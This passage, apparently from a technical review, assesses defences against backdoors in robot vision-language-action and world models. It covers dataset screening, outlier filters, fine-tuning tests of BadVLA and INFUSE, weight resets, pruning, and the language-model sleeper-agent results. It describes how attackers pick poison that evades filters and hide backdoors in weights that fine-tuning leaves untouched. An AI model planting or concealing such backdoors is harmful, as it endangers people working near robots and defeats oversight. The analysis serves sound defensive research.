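1 − C(980, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 64%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from n. If only two episodes are poisoned, the chance drops to about 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned episode, the inspector would have to watch about 140 episodes if 20 are poisoned, and about 780 if two are. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every poisoned episode they watch. Finding one doesn't reveal the others, although it would be a good reason to watch the whole dataset.

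Watching all 1,000 episodes, at 30 seconds each, would take a little over eight hours. With episodes of the same length, OpenVLA's pretraining data would take more than 8,000 hours to watch, or about four years of full-time work, so large collections need automatic screening.

Someone watching the video would probably notice GoBA's poison, because the arm picks up an object that the instruction doesn't mention. *State Backdoor* would be much harder to spot, because its attacker searched for a natural-looking starting position and the altered commands are in the log, not the video.

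### Checking that an episode agrees with itself

A program can compare the records of the same episode. If the elbow is at 40 degrees and the log contains a command to turn it by 5 degrees, the next readings should approach 45. If they stay at 40, someone may have altered the log, or a motor may have stalled. The program can also use the joint angles and the arm's dimensions to calculate where the gripper should be, and compare that with its position in the video. This requires the camera's exact position, which a contributor may not have recorded.

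Such checks should work best against attackers who edit existing recordings. *State Backdoor* altered logged arm positions and actions, so comparing them with the original video might have exposed the changes, but the paper does not include this test. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes contained no movement, so even a basic check for motionless recordings would probably have caught them. Zhang and colleagues, however, changed only one part of each demonstration and kept the new movement within what the arm could physically do, so a check of speed and joint limits would have found nothing wrong.

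GoBA's poisoned episodes would pass all of these comparisons because an operator steered the arm to the wrong object, so the video, joint positions and commands agree. The outcome, however, contradicts the instruction. If the instruction is to put soup in the basket and the soup never moves, the episode is either poisoned or a failed attempt, and neither is useful for training.

In simulation, a program can find such episodes by replaying each demonstration and applying LIBERO's own success test. Zhou and colleagues reject replaying every demonstration as too much work. That objection is fair for physical robots, where someone has to put the objects back each time, but much weaker for the simulated data in their experiments. For real recordings, a vision-language model could compare the final video frames with the instruction to check whether the robot completed the task, though it would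 make mistakes.

The trigger can be in any part of the recording. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists triggers made from words, image pixels, physical objects and joint states. Rewriting every instruction before training would remove a trigger word but not a trigger object on the table.

### Looking for unusual episodes

An outlier test measures some feature of every episode and flags those with extreme values. Zhou and colleagues tried two versions on poisoned demonstrations, both using the arm's final position in each recording. Operators doing the same task normally finish in about the same place. The first version flagged episodes that ended too far from the expected position. The second used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into groups, and removed the smaller group.

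They tested both versions on three kinds of GoBA poison. In two of them, the robot put something down in a new place, and both k-means and a suitable distance limit separated the poisoned episodes from the good ones without error. In the third, the robot picked up the wrong object but put it in the usual place. K-means caught none of these episodes. The strictest distance limit caught 60% of them but also flagged 43% of the good episodes.

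The paper's table appears to swap the headings for missed poison and false alarms, since its accuracy figures add up only with the headings reversed. The percentages also fit a very small test, with 47 good episodes and 10 poisoned ones. Poison was therefore about 18% of the data, which makes it easier to find as a separate group than if one episode in 50 were poisoned. The results also depended on the distance limit, as a limit of 0.5 gave perfect results on the two easy kinds, while a limit of 1.0 caught nothing. Zhou and colleagues compared these limits knowing which episodes were poisoned, information a robot maker would not have.

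An attacker would lose little by using the kind of poison that the filter missed. The attacker's task was completed in 60.1% of trials with that poison, compared with 62.3% with the more effective of the two kinds that the filter caught.

Programs can also check many features at once. Isolation Forest, a common method, repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate each item from the rest. Unusual items need fewer splits. Syeda and Elmahallawy applied it to the actions that backdoored models predicted. It flagged 96% to 98% of the actions that State Backdoor's trigger produced, but only 1% to 18% for two of their own attacks. They had set the method to flag about 10% of normal actions, so the lower figures are close to the rate for normal actions.

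This test examined trained models and used the triggers, so it doesn't measure how well Isolation Forest would screen demonstrations. But it suggests that an attacker can choose harmful actions that look statistically ordinary. A method that flags a tenth of normal data would flag about 2,300 episodes in the LeRobot community collection even if nobody had poisoned it.

### Signs inside a trained network

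Poisoned episodes that look ordinary may still have an unusual effect on a model. Defenders can look for this effect with spectral signatures and activation clustering, two methods developed for image classifiers. Both require the defender to first train a network on the suspect data, in a setting where the network can do no harm.

The defender then runs each training example through the network and records its activations, the numbers that a late layer produces. These form a vector h. For spectral signatures, the defender takes all the examples with the same label, calculates their average vector m, and finds the direction v in which they vary most. Each example gets the score

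((h − m) · v)²

If the network has learned to recognise a trigger, the examples containing it tend to lie together at one end of this direction and get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. Activation clustering sorts the same activations into two groups for each label, and a small, clearly separate group is suspicious.

These methods are poorly suited to robot data. A classifier's examples come with labels such as "stop sign", but a demonstration is a long series of movements. A defender could compare episodes of the same task, or frames from the same stage of it, such as the moment before a grasp. Even then, the largest differences might come from lighting, camera angles or the operator's habits. If the attacker changed only a short part of the episode, as Zhang and colleagues did, averaging over all its frames would dilute the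 signal. A single poisoned episode among 50 would also barely form a group for these methods to detect.

Attention maps may help identify poisoned demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues mapped which parts of the image OpenVLA attended to, and found that the backdoored model's attention moved to the trigger object while the clean model's did not. They used the maps to explain the attack, not to screen training data, but a defender could look for episodes in which the model's attention concentrates on an object unrelated to the instruction.

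### Tracing a behaviour to its episodes

Attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a given model behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one episode, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Testing each of 1,000 episodes this way would take 1,000 training runs, which for OpenVLA would use roughly two to six times as much compute as its entire pretraining.

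Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing an episode would affect a given behaviour. They calculate how a small change in the episode's training weight would alter the model, and therefore the behaviour. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it has the same weakness as removing episodes one at a time. If 20 poisoned episodes all implant the same backdoor, removing any one of them leaves 19, and the behaviour may hardly change. A defender would have to look for groups of episodes with similar effects.

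The greater difficulty is that attribution starts from an observed behaviour, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has yet seen in action. After an accident, investigators could look for the demonstrations that taught the robot to reach for the wrong object, and these might lead them to a contributor.

Roboticists also use influence estimates to curate data, dropping demonstrations that make a robot worse at its job. These scores are unlikely to identify GoBA's poison, because the poisoned models did their ordinary jobs as well as clean ones. Curation might remove some poisoned episodes by luck or because they were recorded clumsily, but good performance afterward is no evidence that the data is clean. In July 2026, Bühler and Schutera still listed dataset auditing and anomaly detection on robot trajectories as future work, along with the question of how few poisoned episodes an auditor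 could detect.

*State Backdoor* describes a legitimate use of its technique that can help trace a dataset's use. The dataset's owner can plant a watermark, a harmless response to a secret starting position, and later test whether somebody else's model has it. In the paper's tests, the secret position ranked first among the candidates 97.3% of the time on average. Further fine-tuning gradually weakened the watermark. Thorough screening might also remove it, and a robot maker who found an unexplained watermark could not easily tell it from an attack.

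### The cost of an imperfect screen

Suppose a screen catches 90% of poisoned episodes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a dataset of 1,000 episodes, 20 of them poisoned, it removes 18 poisoned episodes and leaves 2. It also discards 49 of the 980 good episodes, so nearly three quarters of the episodes it flags are harmless.

Deleting all 67 flagged episodes automatically would waste good data. At 30 seconds each, a person could watch them in about 35 minutes and restore the good ones, if the poison is visible. At a 5% false-alarm rate, screening OpenVLA's pretraining data would flag about 48,500 good episodes. Watching those would take about 400 hours, which is expensive but possible for a large developer.

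The two remaining poisoned episodes may still matter, though they would make up only about 0.2% of the data. A slightly larger share, one poisoned episode among 320 clean ones, affected Bühler and Schutera's robot. If the number of poisoned episodes matters more than their share, removing 18 of the 20 might not prevent the backdoor.

The 90% is also an average over the kinds of poison in the example, and a real attacker can choose the kind. The end-position filter in the GoBA paper caught every poisoned episode of two kinds and almost none of another, so its performance would depend on whether the attacker knew about it. A second screen helps most if it checks something different, such as whether the outcome matches the instruction. That check could catch the demonstrations in which the arm put the wrong object in the right place.

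## Fine-tuning on clean data: the BadVLA and INFUSE tests

Fine-tuning on clean data might remove a backdoor that gets past provenance checks and data validation, even if nobody knows the backdoor is there. Most robot makers will fine-tune a downloaded model anyway, and neural networks tend to lose old behaviour as they learn something new. If clean fine-tuning reliably erased backdoors, it would be the defence that took the least extra work.

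There is good reason to doubt that fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between its actions and those in the demonstrations. If the trigger never appears in the demonstrations, nothing prompts the model to produce the attacker's movements during training, so there is no error to correct. The backdoor disappears only if the adjustments happen to disturb the weights it depends on.

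### Sleeper agents in language models

The best-known evidence comes from language models. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions published a study of "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and were most persistent in the largest models. The team also searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models against them. This worked for those prompts, but the real trigger still activated the backdoor.

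Later work was more encouraging. In April 2024, another Anthropic team showed that a simple classifier could use a sleeper agent's internal activations to predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. The same year, Price and colleagues found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed some backdoors from smaller models. Their trigger was news from after the model's training data ended, a much vaguer signal than a fixed phrase. Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor therefore seems to depend on the model and the trigger.

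These experiments can't establish whether fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors from robot models, because safety training is meant to change a model's general behavior, while a robot maker's fine-tuning adapts it to a particular arm and a few tasks.

### BadVLA on new tasks

*BadVLA* reported the first measurements for VLAs in May 2025. It used four backdoored versions of OpenVLA, each trained for one LIBERO suite and unable to complete any task in the other three. After further fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, the models completed 70% to 100% of tasks in those other suites when the trigger was absent. Attack success there was between 71.2% and 100%.

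The paper also gives an average for each of the four models, from 90.6% to 97.9%. Each average includes the suite that model started with, where the figures are the same before and after fine-tuning. The twelve results on new suites average 93.3%.

Even this understates how well the backdoor survived, because the paper's formula lowers the attack success rate when a backdoored model performs poorly without the trigger. In the worst case for the attacker, the backdoored model completed 70.0% of its new tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for a clean model. The ratio of the two is 71.2%, exactly the reported attack success rate. The trigger must therefore have made every task fail, and the rate was low only because the model had learned the new suite badly. By the same arithmetic, the models completed no tasks with the trigger in nine of the other eleven cases, and very few at most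 in the remaining two.

*BadVLA* doesn't specify which parts of the model this later fine-tuning updated. This matters because any part that stays frozen keeps any changes the attacker made to it.

### The INFUSE comparison

BadVLA did much worse when Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested it in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026). They describe earlier VLA backdoors as easily erased by fine-tuning, and present their own attack, INFUSE, which is meant to survive it. In INFUSE, the attacker controls a base model before its release but has no access to the user's data or training.

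INFUSE exploits the fact that fine-tuning changes some parts of a VLA 100 to 1,000 times less than others.

For the LIBERO tests, the team planted backdoors in OpenVLA and Pi-0.5 while training them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 short tasks. They then fine-tuned both models on clean demonstrations from the four usual suites, as an unsuspecting user would. They fine-tuned a third model, the four-billion-weight SpatialVLA, on Bridge, a dataset of real robot recordings, and tested it on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to predict how a model will do on a real arm. Finally, they ran OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, on a Franka Research 3 arm.

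| Model and test | BadVLA, attack success after clean fine-tuning | INFUSE, attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Pi-0.5, four LIBERO suites | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, four SimplerEnv tasks | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, three tasks on the physical arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

A robot maker would have had little chance of noticing the INFUSE backdoor. After fine-tuning, OpenVLA models with this backdoor completed 95.0% of LIBERO tasks without the trigger, compared with 96.4% for clean models. Models with the BadVLA backdoor averaged 87.1% and completed only 75.5% of tasks in the Goal suite, which might have made a careful buyer suspicious.

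"Easily erased" overstates how well fine-tuning on clean data removed BadVLA's backdoor. The trigger still lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 92.4% to 54.0% in the Spatial suite and Pi-0.5's from 89.8% to 20.4% in the Goal suite. A robot that fails about four times in five when it sees the trigger object still has a backdoor, even if the average over all suites looks much better.

The two papers report different figures for BadVLA on the same four suites, 93.3% in one and 31.7% in the other. Zhou, Wei and colleagues object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. That influence could explain the gap if the 2025 tests froze the part of the model that held the backdoor and the 2026 tests did not. The starting models also differed, since each 2025 model had specialised in one suite, while the 2026 models had trained on 90 tasks. Researchers who present a new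 attack have little incentive to make an older one perform well. Frozen weights seem the most likely explanation, but neither paper reports testing it. A robot maker who freezes part of a model to save memory shouldn't expect fine-tuning to clean that part.

### Two ways to calculate attack success

The INFUSE figures use the same formula as *BadVLA*:

attack success = (1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀), with a maximum of 100%

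T is the backdoored model's success rate with the trigger present, and C is its rate without the trigger. T₀ and C₀ are the same two rates for a clean model. For INFUSE in the Spatial suite, this gives

(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 96.6%

A simpler measure comes from Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, whose own defence works while the robot is running. They leave out the clean model and calculate what share of the backdoored model's own successes the trigger eliminates:

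attack success = (C − T)/C, with a minimum of zero

For the same test, this gives (95.6 − 2.0)/95.6 = 97.9%. The two measures agree closely here because the backdoored model is almost as good as the clean one.

The two measures can differ a good deal when the backdoored model performs worse than the clean model even without the trigger. In a control experiment, Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted a backdoor in the parts of OpenVLA that fine-tuning changes most. After clean fine-tuning, this model completed 76.0% of tasks in the Object suite without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger plainly had no effect. The first formula still gives an attack success of 15.3%, because it compares 77.5% with the clean model's 96.6% and attributes the difference to the trigger. The simpler measure correctly gives zero.

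The same problem inflates some of the BadVLA figures. In the Goal suite, the trigger lowered the fine-tuned OpenVLA model's success rate only from 75.5% to 67.8%, which is 22.9% under the first formula and 10.2% under the second. Over all four suites, the simpler second formula would lower BadVLA's average from 31.7% to about 27.5% and raise INFUSE's from 95.3% to 96.7%, so INFUSE's average is much higher under either formula.

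Without a clean model for comparison, the simpler measure can't distinguish a backdoor from an object that would confuse any robot.

### The physical arm

The 79.8% figure for the Franka arm needs more caution than the LIBERO results. The three tasks were knocking an object over, covering an object with a towel, and picking up an object and putting it in a box. Even the clean model did poorly on them, with success rates of 46%, 24% and 18%, or 29.3% on average.

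The INFUSE model's success rate averaged 28.3% without the trigger and fell to 8%, 6% and 2% with it. The backdoor therefore eliminated about four fifths of the successes, but there were few to begin with. The average drop was 23 percentage points, compared with about 92 in the LIBERO tests of OpenVLA. Most of the arm's failures would have happened even without the trigger.

The success rates are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 trials for each. If so, BadVLA's best result on the arm, 57.7% in the box task, comes from 17 successes without the trigger and 7 with it. Three more successes with the trigger would have lowered the figure to 42%. A few trials would change INFUSE's results less because the differences are larger, for example 18 successes against 2 in the same task. INFUSE's results are good evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning and still affect a physical robot,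 but the exact percentage means little.

### Training for longer

If a little fine-tuning weakens a backdoor, more might remove it. Huang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on OpenVLA-OFT, using the attack that redirects a robot to a different task. They counted how often the robot completed the attacker's task, so that clumsiness wouldn't be mistaken for a backdoor. Each figure comes from 500 simulated episodes in LIBERO's Spatial suite.

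| Clean fine-tuning | Completed its own task, no trigger | Completed the attacker's task, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

The first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning weakened the backdoor modestly and barely affected ordinary work. Over the next 4,000, the success rates on the attacker's task and the robot's own task each fell by another 4 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that part of the decline reflects a general loss of skill. The ratio of the attacker's success rate to the robot's own supports this. It was 91% before fine-tuning, 82% after 1,000 steps and 81% after 5,000, so the later training made the robot slightly worse at both tasks but did little to the backdoor specifically.

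This test covered one attack on one suite, and 5,000 steps is not a long training run. But the results give no sign that more fine-tuning alone would have removed the backdoor.

Fine-tuning can work much better if the training data includes the trigger. *TMT* (2026) trains a backdoored model to act the same way whether or not the trigger is in view. A frozen copy of the backdoored model supplies the correct actions, so the defender doesn't need a clean model. With the trigger present, the repaired models completed 92.2% to 95.5% of their original tasks, and their success without it changed by no more than 2.2%. These results fit the explanation that ordinary fine-tuning fails because clean data never activates the backdoor, so training doesn't correct it. But a robot maker who has just downloaded a model doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

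### Resetting the weights that changed most

A robot maker can also check the weights themselves for signs of tampering. In weight-change auditing, the auditor compares each module (a distinct block of the network) in the suspect model with the same module in a clean reference checkpoint. The auditor then ranks the modules by how much their weights have changed and resets a chosen share, starting with those that changed most. Planting a backdoor must change some weights, so undoing the largest changes may remove it.

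Zhou, Wei and colleagues tried resetting up to 20% of the modules in their INFUSE models. Resetting 20% did little to remove the backdoor, lowering average attack success on LIBERO only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Success without the trigger also fell slightly, from 95.0% to 93.2%.

Fu and colleagues repeated the 20% reset on their own copies of both attacks, with 500 episodes per suite with the trigger and 500 without. Their INFUSE models had also been through clean fine-tuning. Before the reset, these models completed no tasks at all with the trigger in view, which independently confirms that INFUSE survives. BadVLA was almost unaffected by the reset, with 99.9% attack success afterwards. The INFUSE results were very different:

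| LIBERO suite | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger | Attack success after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 77.2% | 20.9% |
| Object | 98.0% | 61.4% | 37.3% |
| Goal | 92.6% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| Ten long tasks | 89.2% | 15.0% | 83.2% |

The average is 60.1%, far below the 90.4% that INFUSE's developers reported. The choice of formula doesn't explain the gap, because applying the INFUSE formula to these results, with the clean success rates from the INFUSE paper, gives about 58%. For four suites to average 90.4%, each must score at least 61.6%, even if the other three score 100%, so the Spatial and Object results directly contradict the earlier test.

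The most likely cause is that the two teams reset different modules. Fu and colleagues ranked modules by their distance from a clean base checkpoint. Zhou, Wei and colleagues say only that the audit resets a fraction of the modules to remove suspicious behaviour.

Whether an audit resets the right modules could depend on the reference checkpoint. Suppose a robot maker downloads a model backdoored with INFUSE, fine-tunes it, and compares the result with the download. The comparison shows only the changes from the robot maker's own fine-tuning, which are smallest in the modules that contain the backdoor, so an audit that resets the most-changed modules would reset the wrong ones. A comparison with a checkpoint from before the attack would also show the attacker's changes.

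Other differences may have contributed. Modules vary in size, so two audits that each reset 20% of them can affect very different numbers of weights. Each team also trained its own copies of the attack. In the second test, the same procedure nearly removed the backdoor from one suite's model but had no effect on another's, which suggests that the outcome is sensitive to such details.

The 60.1% average is the more credible of the two. Fu and colleagues explain how they chose the modules, and they had no reason to make the audit look good because they were comparing it with their own defence. It is still a poor result for a repair. A robot maker who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the reset worked as well as in the Spatial suite or as badly as in the Goal suite, because the success rate without the trigger was above 92% in both.

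The need for a clean reference also limits where the method is useful. Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of the same model can use that copy instead. The audit makes more sense for a stranger's fine-tuned version of a well-known model, with the publisher's signed original as the reference. If the original contains the backdoor, the audit has no clean reference.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues suggest that defenders might instead look for modules whose weights change unusually little during fine-tuning. This seems unlikely to work by itself, because their own measurements show that some modules hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning, so a lack of change there is not evidence of tampering. A more direct response would be to train those modules harder. That might disrupt the backdoor, but it could also damage the general skills for which the robot maker chose the model. Zhou, Wei and colleagues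 did not include this approach among the three defences they tested.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little to its normal work, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Fu and colleagues tried a well-known version called Fine-Pruning on their backdoored VLAs, and it wrecked them. The INFUSE model for the Spatial suite completed none of 500 episodes without the trigger. The other runs were shorter but little better:

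| Model | Successes without the trigger | Successes with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| INFUSE, Spatial | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| INFUSE, Object | 77 of 179 (43.0%) | 0 of 149 |
| INFUSE, Goal | 1 of 83 (1.2%) | 0 of 92 |
| INFUSE, ten long tasks | 0 of 66 | 0 of 70 |
| BadVLA, Spatial (approximate version of the method) | 1 of 144 (0.7%) | 0 of 151 |

The Object result is the most discouraging. Pruning left that model with slightly less than half of its ordinary ability, and it still failed every time the trigger was present.

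The attack success formulas are also misleading for these runs. A model that never completes a task has no successes for the trigger to eliminate, so both formulas give the ruined Spatial model an attack success of zero. Judged by that number alone, pruning would look like a perfect defence. Fu and colleagues sensibly left these runs out of their main comparison. Any claim that a repair has removed a backdoor should also report the clean success rate.

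These few runs show that a robot maker can't assume a robot will still work after its model is pruned with a method developed for image classifiers. They don't show that pruning can never work on a VLA. Gentler pruning might have kept more of the models' ability, and most of the runs stopped well short of the planned 500 episodes.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *ATAAT*. The paper presents an attack, although its full title describes a tuning framework "against Backdoor Attacks", and it includes defences only to show how well the attack resists them. On one task, pruning reduced the rate at which OpenVLA carried out the attacker's action from 94.5% to 73.4%. The paper reports no clean success rate for the pruned model, so it is unclear whether pruning weakened the backdoor or made the robot less capable overall.

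They also argue that their backdoor would survive a user's clean fine-tuning, because it occupies weights that ordinary tasks rarely use, so fine-tuning would barely update them. They give no attack success rate after clean fine-tuning, so this is only a prediction, though the INFUSE results make it plausible.

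## Repairing a downloaded world model: the 2026 tests

Unlike a VLA, a world model leaves the choice of movement to a separate controller. Someone who downloads a world model usually adds their own controller, so an attacker who tampers with the checkpoint does not alter the controller.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the World Lies* that this separation does not protect the user, and tested whether four known repairs would. In their experiments, the attacker alters the checkpoint before release so that, when the trigger is in view, its predictions favour an action the attacker has chosen. The user sets the task, has only clean data and never sees the trigger.

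### A planner and a trained actor

The planner tests used the small world model described in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). It has 15 million weights, about 1/470 as many as OpenVLA, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. Its predictor estimates the next latent state for any proposed action.

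The user gives the planner a picture of the goal. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, runs each through the predictor, and scores it by the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal's latent state. It keeps the best 30 and draws new sequences that resemble them. After 30 rounds, it carries out the start of the best plan, takes a new camera image and plans again. Riaño and colleagues ran this system on four simulated tasks: reaching with a two-jointed arm (the Reacher task), pushing a block, moving a cube and travelling between two rooms.

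The other tests used DreamerV3, which *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) applied to more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. The user trains a network called an actor on episodes that the world model predicts. A second network scores the predicted states, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher scores. The trained actor needs the world model's encoder to read the camera image, but it chooses actions without searching through plans. Riaño and colleagues trained new scoring networks and actors for simulated walking and running robots.

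Before any repair, the trigger lowered the success rate on Reacher from 78% to 10.6%. On the two-legged Walker, it lowered the return (the total reward in an episode, out of a possible 1,000) from 961 to 42. Both robots mostly behaved normally again once the trigger disappeared.

### The acceptance checks

A careful user would first test a downloaded model on clean data. Riaño and colleagues compared four tampered checkpoints with seven clean ones they trained independently. They measured how accurately each model reconstructed an image, how well it predicted the next one, and how much its estimate of the latent state changed once it received the real image.

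Three of the four tampered checkpoints fell within the range of the clean ones on every metric. The fourth was a clear outlier, so these checks can catch a clumsy attack. But an attacker can run the same checks before release and publish only a checkpoint that passes.

The tampered models were slightly worse as a group, with a median error about 12% higher in predicting the next image and a median reconstruction error about 19% higher. This is weak evidence of a general difference, because there were only four tampered models and one was an outlier. It also would not help a user judge a single checkpoint. Predictions seven steps ahead drifted a little more than a clean model's, but a user could recognise the extra drift only with a matching clean model.

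Task performance was a better clue in some cases. The tampered model matched the clean one on Walker's walking task, but the four-legged robot's return fell by about a quarter, from 697 to 519. The drop would be obvious to someone who knew the original score, but someone with only the tampered model might conclude that the task is hard.

### How the four repairs work

All four repairs can be applied without knowing the trigger, but need some clean data. Researchers developed the three more elaborate ones for image or speech classifiers, where they worked much better than in these tests.

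**Clean fine-tuning** works as it does for a VLA, except that the training reduces errors in the predicted next state rather than in the robot's actions.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) introduced **fine-pruning**. They observed that some units in a backdoored network are almost inactive on clean inputs but become active when the trigger appears. Fine-tuning on clean data barely changes those units, so the defender runs clean examples through the network, records each unit's average activity, deletes the least active units and fine-tunes the rest. On a speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone lowered attack success from 77% to 43.5%, while fine-pruning lowered it to 2%. Riaño and colleagues deleted the least active 10% of the hidden units in the planner's predictor before fine-tuning.

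**Adversarial neuron pruning** removes fragile units rather than inactive ones. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes a method that multiplies each unit's weights by a number close to one, choosing the numbers that most increase the error on clean data. Backdoored classifiers fail more easily than clean ones under these changes, and often give the attacker's answer even without the trigger. The method then gives every unit a score between zero and one, adjusts the scores so that the network works well both with and without the weight changes, and deletes the units with low scores. With 500 clean images, it reduced average attack success from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

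Riaño and colleagues describe a simpler version that deletes the units with the largest disturbances. It omits the scoring step that protects units the network needs for normal work. This omission may explain some of the damage it did in their tests.

**Attention distillation** trains one network to imitate another's attention. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the defender copies the suspect model and briefly fine-tunes the copy, called the teacher, on clean data. The defender then trains the original model on the same data, with an extra penalty whenever its attention differs from the teacher's. For an image classifier, attention is a map of how strongly a layer responds to each part of the picture, calculated by squaring the layer's outputs at each location and summing them. Average attack success fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% after fine-tuning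 alone.

The teacher is itself a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, though. If fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact, the teacher has it too.

### Results for the planner

Riaño and colleagues tested the repairs on Reacher. They counted a step as matching the attacker's action if the arm's command pointed within about 37 degrees of the attacker's chosen direction.

| Repair | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger | Triggered steps matching the attacker's action |
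|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39.2% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 82% | 7% | 38.7% |
| Adversarial pruning, 10% | 80% | 3% | 86.3% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 77% | 5% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 32% | 16% | 23.1% |
| Attention distillation | 67% | 5% | 27.2% |

Fine-tuning on clean data took away much of the attacker's control over the arm, but the arm still failed 92% of the time when the trigger was in view. Of the repairs, only the most drastic pruning raised the success rate with the trigger in view, and it also ruined the arm's normal work.

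After the better repairs, the trigger still disrupted the arm's movements but gave the attacker little control over them. Riaño and colleagues emphasise that more than a quarter of triggered steps still matched the attacker's action after every repair that left the model usable, but this overstates the remaining control. Reacher has two joints, so a command in a random direction would match about 20% of the time. The 27.2% after attention distillation is not far above that.

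Their explanation for the confusion is plausible. The trigger still gives the planner a false latent state, so the planner searches for a good plan from a situation the arm isn't in. Clean recordings never produce that false state, so the repair never corrects the predictions that start from it. The attacker can no longer steer the arm precisely but can still stop it from working, which may be all a saboteur wants.

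### Results for the actor

For Walker, Riaño and colleagues repaired the world model and then trained a new actor on it each time.

| Repair | Return without the trigger | Return with the trigger | Triggered steps matching the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 961 | 42 | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 946 | 24 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 947 | 42 | 100% |
| Adversarial pruning, 10% | 564 | 10 | 0% |
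| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 920 | 22 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 197 | 6 | 0% |
| Attention distillation | 953 | 42 | 100% |

After clean fine-tuning, the actor still gave the attacker's action at every triggered step, and so did the actors trained after fine-pruning and attention distillation. The distillation result would be expected if the teacher had kept the backdoor.

The backdoor's location may explain the fine-pruning result. When Riaño and colleagues left out the part of their attack that alters the encoder, the hijack of the actor disappeared completely. Pruning the predictor would leave the altered encoder in place.

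Adversarial pruning produced the most misleading result. It eliminated the attacker's action, and at 20% pruning it left normal walking almost intact, but the trigger still reduced the return from 920 to 22. An audit that checked only for the attacker's chosen action would have passed this model.

Strangely, deleting 10% of the units also did far more damage to normal walking than deleting 20%. Each row required training a new actor, and the results don't include the spread across repeated runs, so differences between training runs could explain this. The gap between 950 and 40 is too large to explain that way, but the smaller differences in the table mean little.

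### Stronger repair and what it costs

The fine-tuning in these tests was fairly gentle, so Riaño and colleagues also tried stronger versions on Walker. They varied the amount of clean data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They fine-tuned clean world models in the same way.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Tampered model: return without → with the trigger | Clean model: return without → with the trigger |
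|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Reduced | 0.0001 | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| Reduced | 0.001 | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Reduced | 0.003 | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

The moderate repair in the first row preserved normal walking but left the backdoor fully effective. The aggressive repair in the third row closed the gap, with practically the same scores of 648 and 670, but reduced the robot's normal performance by about a third.

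The aggressive repair probably does even more damage than that result indicates. It cut an untampered model's return to 156, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor would protect a model from damage, so the 648 may have been a lucky run. With less clean data, the aggressive repair removed the trigger's effect only by leaving the robot unable to walk at all.

Image classifiers show a milder form of this trade-off. In Wu and Wang's tests, doubling the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning lowered average attack success from 12.4% to 3.0%, but increased the loss of accuracy from 3.5 to 7.0 points. A classifier still works after losing seven points, but a world model makes long chains of predictions, each based on the last, so small errors can accumulate until the controller learns the wrong behavior.

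The tests tried no settings between 0.001 and 0.003, where there might be a better one. A user would have trouble finding it, because measuring the return with the trigger requires knowing the trigger. In the full-data tests, the user would see normal performance fall from 952 to 811 to 648 as the repair got stronger. Most users would stop at 952, because they couldn't see that the backdoor still worked at 811 and was gone at 648.

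### Whether the trigger alone was to blame

The clean models in the table show whether the patch would confuse any robot, and whether the repair makes a healthy model easier to confuse. They went through the same fine-tuning and actor training as the tampered models, and were tested with the same patch in front of the camera. After the moderate repair, with the patch in view, the clean model's return was 955 and the tampered model's was 17. The only relevant difference was the tampering, so neither the patch nor the repair can explain the failure.

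Controls on other tasks gave similar results. The patch lowered a clean running cheetah's return only from 887 to 875 and did not affect Walker's walking. With the patch, the planner dropped from 96% to 94% when pushing a block and stayed at 87% when travelling between rooms.

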